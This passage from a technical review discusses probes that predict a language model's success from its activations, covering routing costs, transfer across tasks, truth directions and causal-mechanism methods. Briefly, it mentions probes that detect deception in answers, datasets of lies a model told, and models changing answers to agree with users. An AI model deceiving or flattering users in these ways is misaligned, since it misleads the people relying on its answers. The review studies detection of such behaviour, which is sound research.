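| AMC (not in the average) | 60.3% → 83.7% | about 485 | 0.793 → 0.691 | 0.692 → 0.625 |

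AIME has 28 successes and two failures, which makes 56 success-failure pairs, and the probe's score of 0.375 means it ordered 21 of them correctly. With so few failures, random guessing would produce scores around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.21, so this result is almost no evidence of how well the probe works. Excluding AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77.

The drop on the AMC problems is real, because it rests on hundreds of failures. One proposed explanation is that longer reasoning leaves the signal in the activations, but in a form that a linear probe can't detect because it only computes a weighted sum. The evidence is that a small neural network averaged 0.76 at high effort, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. That advantage again comes entirely from AIME, where the network ordered 48 of the 56 pairs correctly. On MATH and GSM8K the network did worse than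 the linear probe, and its predictions of AMC success rates correlated with the true rates at 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

At high effort, the outcomes themselves probably became harder to predict from the question. The word-frequency baseline supports this explanation over a change in how the model encodes its success. The baseline doesn't use the activations, so such a change could not affect it, yet on AMC it lost 35% of its distance from 0.5, the same as the probe. On MATH, neither lost anything. Random errors in the grades would cause equal proportional losses, because they shrink every predictor's distance from 0.5 by the same factor.

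Several things could explain this. More of the remaining failures may be chance errors on problems the model usually solves, and five answers are too few to distinguish these from real weaknesses. The success rates also cluster near 1, so they vary less. And the training set of 640 AMC problems would contain only about 100 failures at high effort, compared with 250 at low effort, which gives a predictor less to learn from.

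The signal may really be weaker in some models trained to reason, which would make their success harder to predict from the prompt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort both solve 91.4% of MATH, but the probe scores 0.739 on the first and 0.842 on the second. It scores 0.838 on the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, which lacks the reasoning training. Sampling fifty answers at each effort level and training each probe on the same number of failures would show how much of the decline remains.

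### Choosing which model to ask

A success probe has an obvious use in routing, which means sending each question to the cheapest model likely to solve it. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted a probe to each of five candidates: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort levels. For each question, their router picks the candidate with the highest value of

predicted probability of success − λ × cost,

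where cost is on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much saving money matters. Suppose λ is 0.2, a cheap model costs 0 and an expensive one costs 1. If their predicted chances are 0.70 and 0.95, the expensive model wins by 0.75 to 0.70. If the cheap model's chance is 0.90, it wins instead. The rule compares probabilities across models, so the probes need the right level as well as the right order.

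The costs below are for the whole MATH test set, at a commercial provider's prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B for everything | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort, for everything | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort, for everything | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random choice of model | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
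| Perfect knowledge of who will succeed | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router matches the most expensive option at 69% less cost, hence the advertised saving of up to 70%. But using medium effort for every question would save 71% and lose only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Compared with that, the probes add 0.7 points for an extra 78 cents. The conference abstract of *LLMs Encode Their Failures* says the router exceeds the best single model. At the 69% saving, it does so by a tenth of a point, or about five questions in 5,000. Its accuracy rises more clearly, to 93.1%, when the saving is 35%.

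On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone got 94.5% right for $0.43, and the router cost $0.47 to do as well. On AIME, the router matched the best model's 93.3% at about a third less cost, though on only 30 problems. The router's figures come from a sweep over many values of λ, but a developer has to fix λ before seeing the results and may do somewhat worse.

### Before and during a chain of thought

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could predict if a model would solve a problem before it began its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three collections of problems: multiple-choice algebra questions, Chinese school exams and mathematics olympiads. For each model and collection, they assembled 10,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems. The model had solved half of the problems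 in each set, so guessing whether it succeeded would give 50% accuracy.

The probe was a small neural network that read the model's activations from one layer at the last token of the prompt. Its predictions were correct for 60% to 76.4% of the problems, depending on the model and collection. A classifier that used BERT, an older text model, instead of these activations was correct for 53.5% to 69.1%. The probe was more accurate in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the reported layer seems to be the best of 33 on those same problems, which favours the probe. The smallest differences are therefore weak evidence that the probe is better, but the two largest, 6.5 and 7.3 points, are harder to dismiss.

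It is less clear what the probe predicts. The researchers cut every answer off at 512 tokens, and Llama's olympiad solutions averaged 402, so some were probably cut off before they were finished. A probe could then do well by recognising problems that need a long solution.

Reading the activations later in the reasoning did not always make the probe more accurate. For Llama, accuracy on olympiad problems was 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% at the end, while on algebra questions it rose from 60% to 69.4%. Such gains need careful interpretation because the text itself can reveal that an answer is wrong. On Mistral's algebra answers, the probe's accuracy rose from 67.4% at nine-tenths of the answer to 80.2% at the end, but the text classifier also improved, to 71.8%. Many of Mistral's wrong answers end with a claim that the options must contain a mistake.

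Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a more elaborate system called Gnosis, a network of about 5 million parameters attached to an unchanged language model. Gnosis uses the final-layer activation of every token in the question and answer, and the attention patterns of every layer, compressing both to a fixed size. They trained it on roughly 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. The table compares Gnosis with a probe that uses only the final answer token, for answers by the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

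| Test | Gnosis AUROC | Final-token probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Trivia | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.80 | 0.69 |

These scores are much higher than those of most probes on the prompt, as expected, since Gnosis takes the answer as input. Its accuracy is close to its peak after 40% of the answer, although it was trained only on complete answers. Ghasemabadi and Niu propose using this to stop failing answers early. In practice, nobody can tell when an unfinished answer is 40% complete, and the model may already have written its result by then.

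Gnosis also works on other models from the same family. When trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, it scored 0.93 on mathematics answers from a 4-billion-parameter model in the family, close to the 0.96 scored by a version trained on that larger model. Ghasemabadi and Niu infer that errors look alike inside models of different sizes. But models from the same family also tend to get the same questions wrong, so a system that had partly learned question difficulty would transfer just as well. The paper compares Gnosis with reward models and a large language model used as a judge, but not with a predictor trained on the question alone.

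### Forecasting the answer's activations

In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) predict the activations that a model will produce while answering, rather than a grade. They gave Qwen3.5-9B 500,000 prompts from real conversations, sampled four answers to each, and averaged the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer. They then trained a second network, the metamodel, to predict this average from the activations on the prompt. R², which is 0 for a prediction that always gives the overall average and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.87 on new conversations. It was 0.73 and 0.68 on two other sets of prompts not used in training.

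A forecast of a model's activations can have a high R² without capturing whether the model succeeds. Answers about cooking and tax law have very different activations, so a metamodel can score well by predicting the subject and style. The activations for a right and a wrong answer to the same tax question may differ very little.

He and Jiralerspong checked whether the forecasts retain information about behaviour. They trained probes on real answers to detect problems such as deception or content about self-harm, then applied them to the forecast activations. For all four groups of behaviour, this worked better than predicting directly from the prompt, though sometimes only slightly. The forecast can't contain information that the prompt's activations lack, since the metamodel computes it from them. The benefit probably arises because the metamodel first learns how answers vary from 500,000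 unlabelled prompts. Whether the same holds for correctness is untested.

In another experiment relevant to all the probes in this section, they forecast Qwen3.5's answers from the prompt activations of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. With 100,000 training prompts, R² was 0.81, compared with 0.86 using Qwen3.5's own prompt activations. For Google's Gemma 4, the figures were 0.82 and 0.85. Most of the information these forecasts use is evidently something any competent reader could work out from the prompt. A success probe might rely on the same kind of shared information. A good test would be to fit the probe to another model's activations for the same questions and have it predict the original model's success. If it did equally well, its accuracy would not depend on anything specific to the original model.

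### Hard questions and failed attempts

A probe on the prompt gives every attempt at a question the same score, so it can rank questions but can't tell which of two attempts at one question will succeed. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates these two abilities. Let *q* be the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. Then

overall AUROC = q × AUROC within questions + (1 − q) × AUROC between questions.

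A probe on the prompt has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within questions. Most studies grade one attempt per question, which makes *q* zero, so their AUROC reflects only the ranking of questions. This isn't a problem for a router, which has to choose a model before any attempt exists, but it undermines claims that a probe reading the first few tokens of an answer can detect how that particular attempt is going.

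Bulut rebuilt a probe for predicting success, which David had published in 2025, using 128 MATH problems with 256 answers each from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After four tokens of the answer, the probe's overall AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. When it was scored within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, its AUROC was 0.496, about chance. Its apparent success came entirely from separating hard problems from easy ones. Bulut then trained a new probe only on how each attempt differed from the others at the same problem, and it reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of that signal came from three problems with few failures, and in two of them the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones.

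In the same data, information about difficulty faded from the most recent token as the model wrote, and was almost gone after 16 tokens. Bulut suggests that this fading also explains why probes do worse at higher reasoning effort. It can't be the direct cause for GPT-OSS-20B, because at every level of effort that model's probes were applied to the prompt, before any reasoning.

Even ranking questions may not require the model's activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small language models write the conclusions of logical arguments. In tests of transfer, a baseline using four features of the problem, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe on the activations just before the answer. These arguments are artificial, and their difficulty may depend more on such features than the difficulty of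 competition problems does. On MATH, the activations beat question length and word frequencies, but those comparisons don't show how much the activations would add to a full description of each problem's difficulty.

Testing a probe on new questions from the same dataset also doesn't reveal whether it relies on cues specific to that dataset. For GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, a probe fitted on MATH scored 0.860 on new MATH problems. A probe fitted on GSM8K, which also contains math problems with a single final answer to check, scored 0.656 on those MATH problems.

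## Testing probes on other kinds of task

Moving a probe to a different subject is a harder test than moving it between two sets of mathematics problems, because fewer of the cues associated with success on the first task also apply to the second.

### A trivia probe on five new tasks

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran this test on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted a difference-of-means direction, which points from the average activation for wrong answers to the average for right ones. They used training questions from TriviaQA, a large general-knowledge collection, and found that about 2,560 questions gave as good a direction as the full set.

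They applied this direction unchanged to the school math word problems in GSM8K and to questions such as which country Hungerford is in, when Thabo Mbeki was born, which country won a particular Olympic gold medal and what 5 plus 2 is. The table gives the AUROC for each model and task.

| Model | TriviaQA | Cities | Birth years | Arithmetic | Medals | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
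| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.858 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.837 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.844 | 0.670 | 0.578 |

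For five of the six models, the direction predicts success better on cities than on the trivia it came from, and the same is true of arithmetic. Success is easier to predict on some tasks than on others, so a direction can score high on a new task and still predict less well than one derived from that task.

The baselines were the confidence each model stated when asked and classifiers trained on embeddings of the trivia questions' text. Here are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

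| Method | TriviaQA | Cities | Birth years | Arithmetic | Medals | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in activations | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| Question text, logistic regression | 0.759 | 0.672 | 0.583 | 0.449 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
| Question text, decision trees | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.516 | 0.398 | 0.501 | 0.543 |
| Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.694 | 0.594 | 0.913 | 0.665 | 0.598 |

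On trivia, logistic regression on the question text beats the direction for five of the six models, and the decision trees beat it for all six. But on new tasks other than the word problems, the direction beats every baseline in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and task. The exceptions are medals for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the text classifier scores 0.622, and arithmetic for Llama 3.3 70B, where stated confidence scores 0.913. According to the paper's text, the direction scores 28 to 39 points above the best baseline on arithmetic, but in its main table the difference ranges from 8 points below to 35 above.

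Stated confidence does not seem to improve consistently with scale. On arithmetic, it was nearly useless for the five smaller models, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.62. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked two more recent models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for their chances of answering correctly before they answered. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, depending on the model and the subject.

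### What the trivia direction might be detecting

The direction differs from the text classifiers in two ways. It comes from activations, and it is a much simpler predictor, so it is less able to learn the peculiarities of trivia. Simplicity seems to matter, because the decision trees beat logistic regression on trivia for every model but did worse in 27 of the 30 transfers. Computing a difference of means on the text embeddings would show how much of the direction's advantage comes from the activations.

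The direction may track how familiar the subject of a question is. When Mistral 7B gave birth years, its highest-scoring correct answers included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of its highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne. Familiarity would also help predict which answers about cities and medals are correct. It can't explain the arithmetic result in the same way, but a rule based on the operation and the number of digits might predict arithmetic errors as well as the direction does. The baselines don't include such a rule.

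Some of the direction's success also comes from refusals. Several models answered some questions with "I don't know", which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted as wrong. These replies lie further towards the failure end of the direction than ordinary mistakes do. Recomputing the scores without them would show how well the direction separates right answers from wrong ones.

The cutoff, the score above which a probe predicts success, may not carry over to a new kind of task even when the ranking does. For Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.835 on arithmetic, but a cutoff set on trivia gave an accuracy of 52% there. A direction and cutoff both fitted on arithmetic gave 94%. A developer who wanted to use the trivia probe on arithmetic would therefore need some graded arithmetic answers to set the cutoff.

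### The failure on word problems

No direction scores above 0.601 on GSM8K, and the baselines do no better. The activations do contain a modest signal that the trivia direction fails to capture. Classifiers fitted on the GSM8K word problems themselves had accuracies of 65% to 67%, compared with 50% for those fitted on trivia. These figures appear to give successes and failures equal weight, so guessing would get 50%.

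The choice of layer accounts for part of the weak transfer. For Llama 3.3 70B, layer 76 of 80 was chosen using trivia questions. At layer 32, the trivia direction would have scored 0.979 on arithmetic and 0.625 on word problems. Picking the best layer separately for each model raises the word-problem scores to between 0.55 and 0.68. These scores are an upper limit on this kind of transfer, because picking those layers requires grades from the new task.

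The word problems were also presented with an unusual prompt. Its examples gave final answers without steps, which encouraged the models to answer at once, and the models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 94.5% of the problems from the same benchmark. The trivia probes therefore failed to transfer to something close to mental arithmetic. This result doesn't show whether a trivia probe could predict success when a model writes out its working.

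### Forecasting an answer and judging one

Researchers disagree about whether a single direction can work across many tasks, but most of their evidence comes from probes that judge finished text. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, read the activations at the end of the model's own answer. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, gave models right and wrong answers that the models had not written. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave models true and false statements. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mostly did the same, though some of their tests used lies that the model itself had told.

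A judging probe can use information about how well an answer fits its question, while a forecasting probe must predict later success from the question alone. A model can also correctly classify a statement as true without being able to generate it.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, trained both kinds of probe on the same activations. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, and they then showed it each answer again and recorded the activation at the line break straight after it. From this activation, a linear probe predicted whether the model would go on to accept or reject its answer, with an AUROC of 0.986. The model's verdict was itself often mistaken, as it accepted 68% of its wrong answers. Among the wrong answers that the model went on to change, a probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.614,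 though this was better than the 0.475 from the model's stated confidence and token probabilities.

Findings about judging probes therefore apply to forecasts only by analogy. They are most useful for showing how transfer can fail, because the geometry is the same for both.

### How a probe can score below chance

Some transfers have an AUROC far below 0.5, which means the probe ranks failures above successes. This can happen even when the activations for the new task contain a clear signal.

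Suppose an activation has two entries, and every question lies exactly at the average for its group.

| Group | Activation | Score from trivia direction (2, 1) | Score from word-problem direction (−1, 1) | Second entry alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, success | (3, 2) | 8 | −1 | 2 |
| Trivia, failure | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Word problem, success | (1, 2) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Word problem, failure | (2, 1) | 5 | −1 | 1 |

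The trivia direction is (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1), so its score is twice the first entry plus the second. (Subtracting the midpoint and dividing by the length of the direction would not change the order.) On word problems, every failure scores 5 and every success scores 4, an AUROC of 0. The direction fitted on word problems separates them perfectly, but it ranks every trivia failure above every trivia success. The second entry alone separates successes from failures in both tasks. The trivia probe fails on word problems because it also uses the first entry, which is higher for successes in trivia but higher for failures in word problems.

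Reversing the sign of the trivia probe would fix it, but only someone with graded word problems would know to do that.

Poulis and colleagues found a case of this in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probe was almost perfect on the original statements but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones. The early layers had a signal that pointed one way for true statements without "not" and the opposite way for true statements with it. By the middle layers, a probe fitted in the same way worked on both kinds of statement. A researcher who had tested probes only at layer 7 would have concluded that the model has no general signal for truth.

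Cho and colleagues fitted probes on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and tested them on HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up answers. The AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47 for the six models they list, while probes fitted on HaluEval itself scored 0.98 to 0.99. They conclude that both datasets contain a signal for correctness, but in different directions.

The HaluEval signal may not reflect correctness. A probe on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval but only 0.58 on school science questions. A model this small is unlikely to encode which HaluEval answers are true, so the probe more plausibly detected a difference in how the right and wrong answers were written. Answer length alone scored 0.54 on TruthfulQA, too low to explain the results there, and the same check is needed for HaluEval.

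A score below 0.5 can also result from how the training data is labelled. In one of Ying and colleagues' datasets, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements are labelled as lies because the user expects false ones. A probe fitted with those labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, as would be expected if it had partly learned to recognise truth but with truth labelled as lying.

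### How different are the directions?

To compare two probes directly, researchers measure the angle between their directions. The cosine of this angle is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) ones and −1 for opposite ones. Azizian and colleagues fitted linear probes on seven datasets: three of general-knowledge questions, one each of reading comprehension and biology, and two of mathematics word problems. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which they describe as near-orthogonal.

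That threshold, a cosine of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees), is loose. Activations in this model have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions would almost always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05. A cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would therefore indicate that two probes have a lot in common.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the cosine in a way that the word "orthogonal" hides. In the simplest case, the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, and the new task's own probe is the best possible one. Then

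AUROC after transfer = Φ(cosine × Φ⁻¹(AUROC of the new task's own probe)),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability under the bell curve. If the task's own probe scores 0.90, a probe at a cosine of 0.5 to it would still score 0.74. Only a cosine of 0 would bring it down to 0.5.

Real activations are less simple than the formula assumes. The directions fitted on TruthfulQA and HaluEval had an absolute cosine of only 0.08. Even if the cosine were negative, the formula would give an AUROC of about 0.43, well above the lowest score of 0.18. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, so two nearly perpendicular probes can give strongly conflicting scores.

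Ying and colleagues adjust for this by weighting the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb).

In Llama 3.3 70B, a linear fit on this measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Azizian and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.59 between ordinary cosine similarity and how well a probe transferred, which means cosine similarity explained 35% of the variation in transfer.

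The 98% partly follows from what the weighted cosine measures, which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. One of these probes was fitted on the test dataset and separates its classes almost perfectly, so a probe whose scores closely match must also do well. Computing the weighted cosine also requires graded examples from the new task, which could be used to test the probe directly. The measure can therefore help explain why a probe failed to transfer, but it can't predict the failure in advance.

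Azizian and colleagues also used sparse probes, which use only a few of the 3,584 entries. For most pairs of tasks, the entries chosen overlapped by less than 15%. This is weak evidence that the tasks have separate signals, because several entries can carry much the same information. In that case, a sparse probe keeps one and drops the rest, and a small change in the data can alter which one.

Where probes succeed and fail is more informative than the angles. In Azizian and colleagues' tests, probes transferred among the three general-knowledge datasets but not to or from biology or mathematics. In Ying and colleagues' tests, probes transferred well between five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and judgements of right and wrong. The same probes scored about 0.55 on cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with the user.

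The number of steps a task needs may matter more than its subject. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe on single sums such as 37 + 15 = 52, and at layer 25 it averaged 0.96 on statements about cities but did much worse on sums with two or three operations. Similarly, a probe fitted on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 when the list had five cities, though a probe fitted on the longer lists scored 0.82. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar pattern with their forecasting probes, where the trivia direction worked on simple arithmetic but failed on problems with several steps. But tasks with more steps also have longer text, and neither study separates the two effects.

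The prompt also affects transfer. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probes for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those fitted without it. With such instructions, a probe fitted on two-operation sums transferred well to facts about cities, at 0.96, but poorly without them. So two studies that differ only in their prompts could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

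### Training on several tasks at once

Probes fitted on a single task may fail to find a general direction even if one exists, as in the two-entry example. Ying and colleagues therefore fitted one probe on all their datasets together. On new examples from those datasets, it did about as well as the best separate probes. To look for directions specific to one dataset, they then removed the general directions from the activations and fitted new probes on single datasets. This gave directions that worked on their own dataset but were near chance on the others. They conclude that general and specific directions both exist, and that a probe fitted on one task picks up a mixture of the two.

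This reconciles many of the conflicting results, but predicting success on the training tasks is a weaker test of a probe than predicting it on an unfamiliar family of tasks. Suppose that a model's success changes only the first entry of an activation in trivia, only the second in arithmetic and only the third in coding. Adding the first two entries gives a single direction that predicts success in both trivia and arithmetic, even though the two tasks share no signal of success. On coding, this direction scores 0.5, which is chance level. A probe trained on several tasks can therefore combine a separate detector for each task, and testing it on those same tasks can't reveal this.

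Azizian and colleagues' results fit that description, because a probe trained on all seven of their tasks did about as well as one made by adding up seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues' joint probe must also contain more than a measure of literal truth, because it did well on the dataset where true statements count as lies.

The stronger test is to leave a whole task out of the probe's training data. Cho and colleagues fitted probes on three datasets and tested them on a fourth. The table gives the average over three choices of test set: school science, common sense and fact-checking.

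| Model | Fitted on TruthfulQA only | Fitted on three datasets, excluding the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |

These are real gains on data that the probes had not seen. The GPT-2 models barely benefited, but they are smaller and also lack instruction training, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. The average also excludes HaluEval, the dataset on which transfer failed worst. The remaining test sets all involve short factual or common-sense material, so they are more alike than trivia and mathematics are.

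The result was worse with a wider range of tasks. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of their seven tasks and tested it on the one left out, and accuracy fell substantially in every case. They then tried to rebuild the left-out task's probe as a weighted sum of the other six tasks' probe directions, choosing the weights with the left-out task's own grades. The rebuilt probe still did not match one fitted directly on that task. A more elaborate predictor with 16 small networks was no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

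They also tested using such a probe to decide which answers to trust, aiming to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on the unfamiliar task. An ordinary cutoff accepted 34% of them on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious method for setting the cutoff lowered the average to 9%, but accepted only 24% of the right answers.

The two studies also differ in how they collected right and wrong answers. Cho and colleagues paired right and wrong answers to the same question, so the probe could not use the question's difficulty to tell them apart. Azizian and colleagues graded the model's own answers, so their probes could learn which questions in a dataset tend to be hard. Signs of difficulty probably differ more between trivia and mathematics than signs of a bad answer do, which would make probes like Azizian and colleagues' transfer less well. Forecasting probes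 depend even more on signs of difficulty.

Kale's experiments come closest to testing this for forecasts. For five open models, Kale trained predictors on activations from before the answer to reproduce the output of a probe that reads activations after it. These predictors transferred to new datasets within the same domain (factual recall, logic or mathematics), where they generally had a lower calibration error than probes trained directly on the grades. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the share of answers that are right. Between domains, whether the predictors kept this advantage depended on the model and the number of training examples. Kale also limited each dataset to at most 65% successes or 65% failures, so a predictor moved between tasks with very different success rates would probably be even less well calibrated.

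## Predicting behaviour on altered inputs from mechanisms

An ordinary probe can pick up anything that accompanied success in its training data, which helps explain why many probes transfer poorly to other kinds of task. Researchers may do better if they work out how a model solves a task and then measure only the part of the computation that produces the answer. They should then be able to predict whether the model will answer a reworded prompt correctly by checking whether that part still works.

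Two studies seem to disagree about predicting a model's behaviour from its internal mechanisms. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a language model that cause its answers and used them to predict which answers to altered questions would be right. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models and predicted how each would treat unfamiliar inputs. Some internal patterns that accompanied a behaviour in these models did not cause it, and some worked against it.

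### Finding a variable inside the network

Huang and colleagues start from a high-level causal model, which is a short description of the steps by which a network might solve a task. In their PriceTag task, a question gives two bounds and a price, and asks whether the price lies between the bounds. The description, which they took from earlier research, has two intermediate variables:

- *P* is true if the price is above the lower bound.
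- *Q* is true if the price is below the upper bound.

The answer is yes if both are true, and no otherwise.

To find where the network represents *P*, if it does so at all, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on one question, the source, and record an activation. They then run it on another question, the base, and partway through overwrite part of its activation with the matching part from the source. They change nothing else and let the network finish its computation. If the overwritten part represents *P*, the network's answer to the base should change exactly as the high-level model predicts when *P* is set to its value from the source.

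Networks usually spread a variable over many entries of an activation, so the part to overwrite is a direction or a small set of directions. For a single direction *u* of length 1,

new activation = h(base) + [(h(source) − h(base)) · u] u.

Suppose *u* is (0.6, 0.8), the base activation is (1, 2) and the source activation is (5, 0). Their projections onto *u* are 2.2 and 3.0. The intervention adds 0.8 times *u* to the base, which gives (1.48, 2.64). The result has the source's projection of 3.0 and differs from the base only along *u*.

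Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) learns which directions to intervene on. It runs many interventions and adjusts the directions to make the answer predicted by the high-level model more probable, while keeping the network's weights fixed. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of questions, all of which the network had answered correctly. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions that produce the predicted answer. A high value means that the directions control the answer in the way the high-level model predicts.

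### Counterfactual simulation on a price question

Counterfactual simulation uses these directions to judge an answer to a new question. Suppose that every question in the search used dollar signs, and a new one asks whether an item costing £7 costs between £5 and £9. The right answer is yes. The check then runs as follows:

1. Let the network answer the £ question, and record its activations. This question is the source.
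2. Choose a base in which only *P* is false, such as an item costing $2 with bounds of $4 and $8. The network has correctly answered no.
3. Copy the *P* directions from the source into this base. If the source represents *P* as true, the base's answer should switch to yes.
4. Do the same for *Q*, using a base in which only *Q* is false, such as an item costing $11 with the same bounds.
5. Repeat this with other bases. The score is the share of new answers that match what the high-level model predicts, given the network's answer to the £ question.

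If the network answered yes to the £ question, *P* and *Q* should both be true, and both kinds of base should switch to yes. When they do, the score is high and the method predicts a correct answer. If the network answered no but the copied directions still switch both bases to yes, its answer does not follow from its own two checks, so something else, perhaps the unfamiliar symbol, must have influenced it. The score is then low, and the method predicts an error.

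The method can miss mistakes inside the mechanism. If the network represents £7 as below £5 and therefore answers no, the interventions will give results consistent with that wrong answer. A researcher could catch the mistake by taking the expected value of *P* from the question itself, but would then need to know the right value, which in a task this simple largely determines the right answer too.

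Unlike an ordinary probe, counterfactual simulation needs no examples of wrong answers, but it has to run the network again for every base. Huang and colleagues also tried value probing, which takes less compute. It trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the directions and uses the classifier's confidence as the score.

### Five tasks and ten changes

They tested these methods mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides PriceTag, there were four tasks:

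- In indirect object identification, a sentence names two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model has to give the other. The key variable is whether that name came first or second.
- In RAVEL, the model names the country that a city is in.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.
- In UnlearnHP, the prompt tells the model to pretend it knows nothing about Harry Potter and then asks which book a passage comes from. The model succeeds if it does not give away the book.

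The researchers changed each task's input in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy but left the method of solving the task the same. They chose layers and directions using only unaltered questions. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

The table shows seven of the ten changes. The confidence column uses the best of four scores computed from the probabilities of the model's output tokens.

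| Task and change | Model accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, prompt in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, unhelpful worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
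| UnlearnHP, longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

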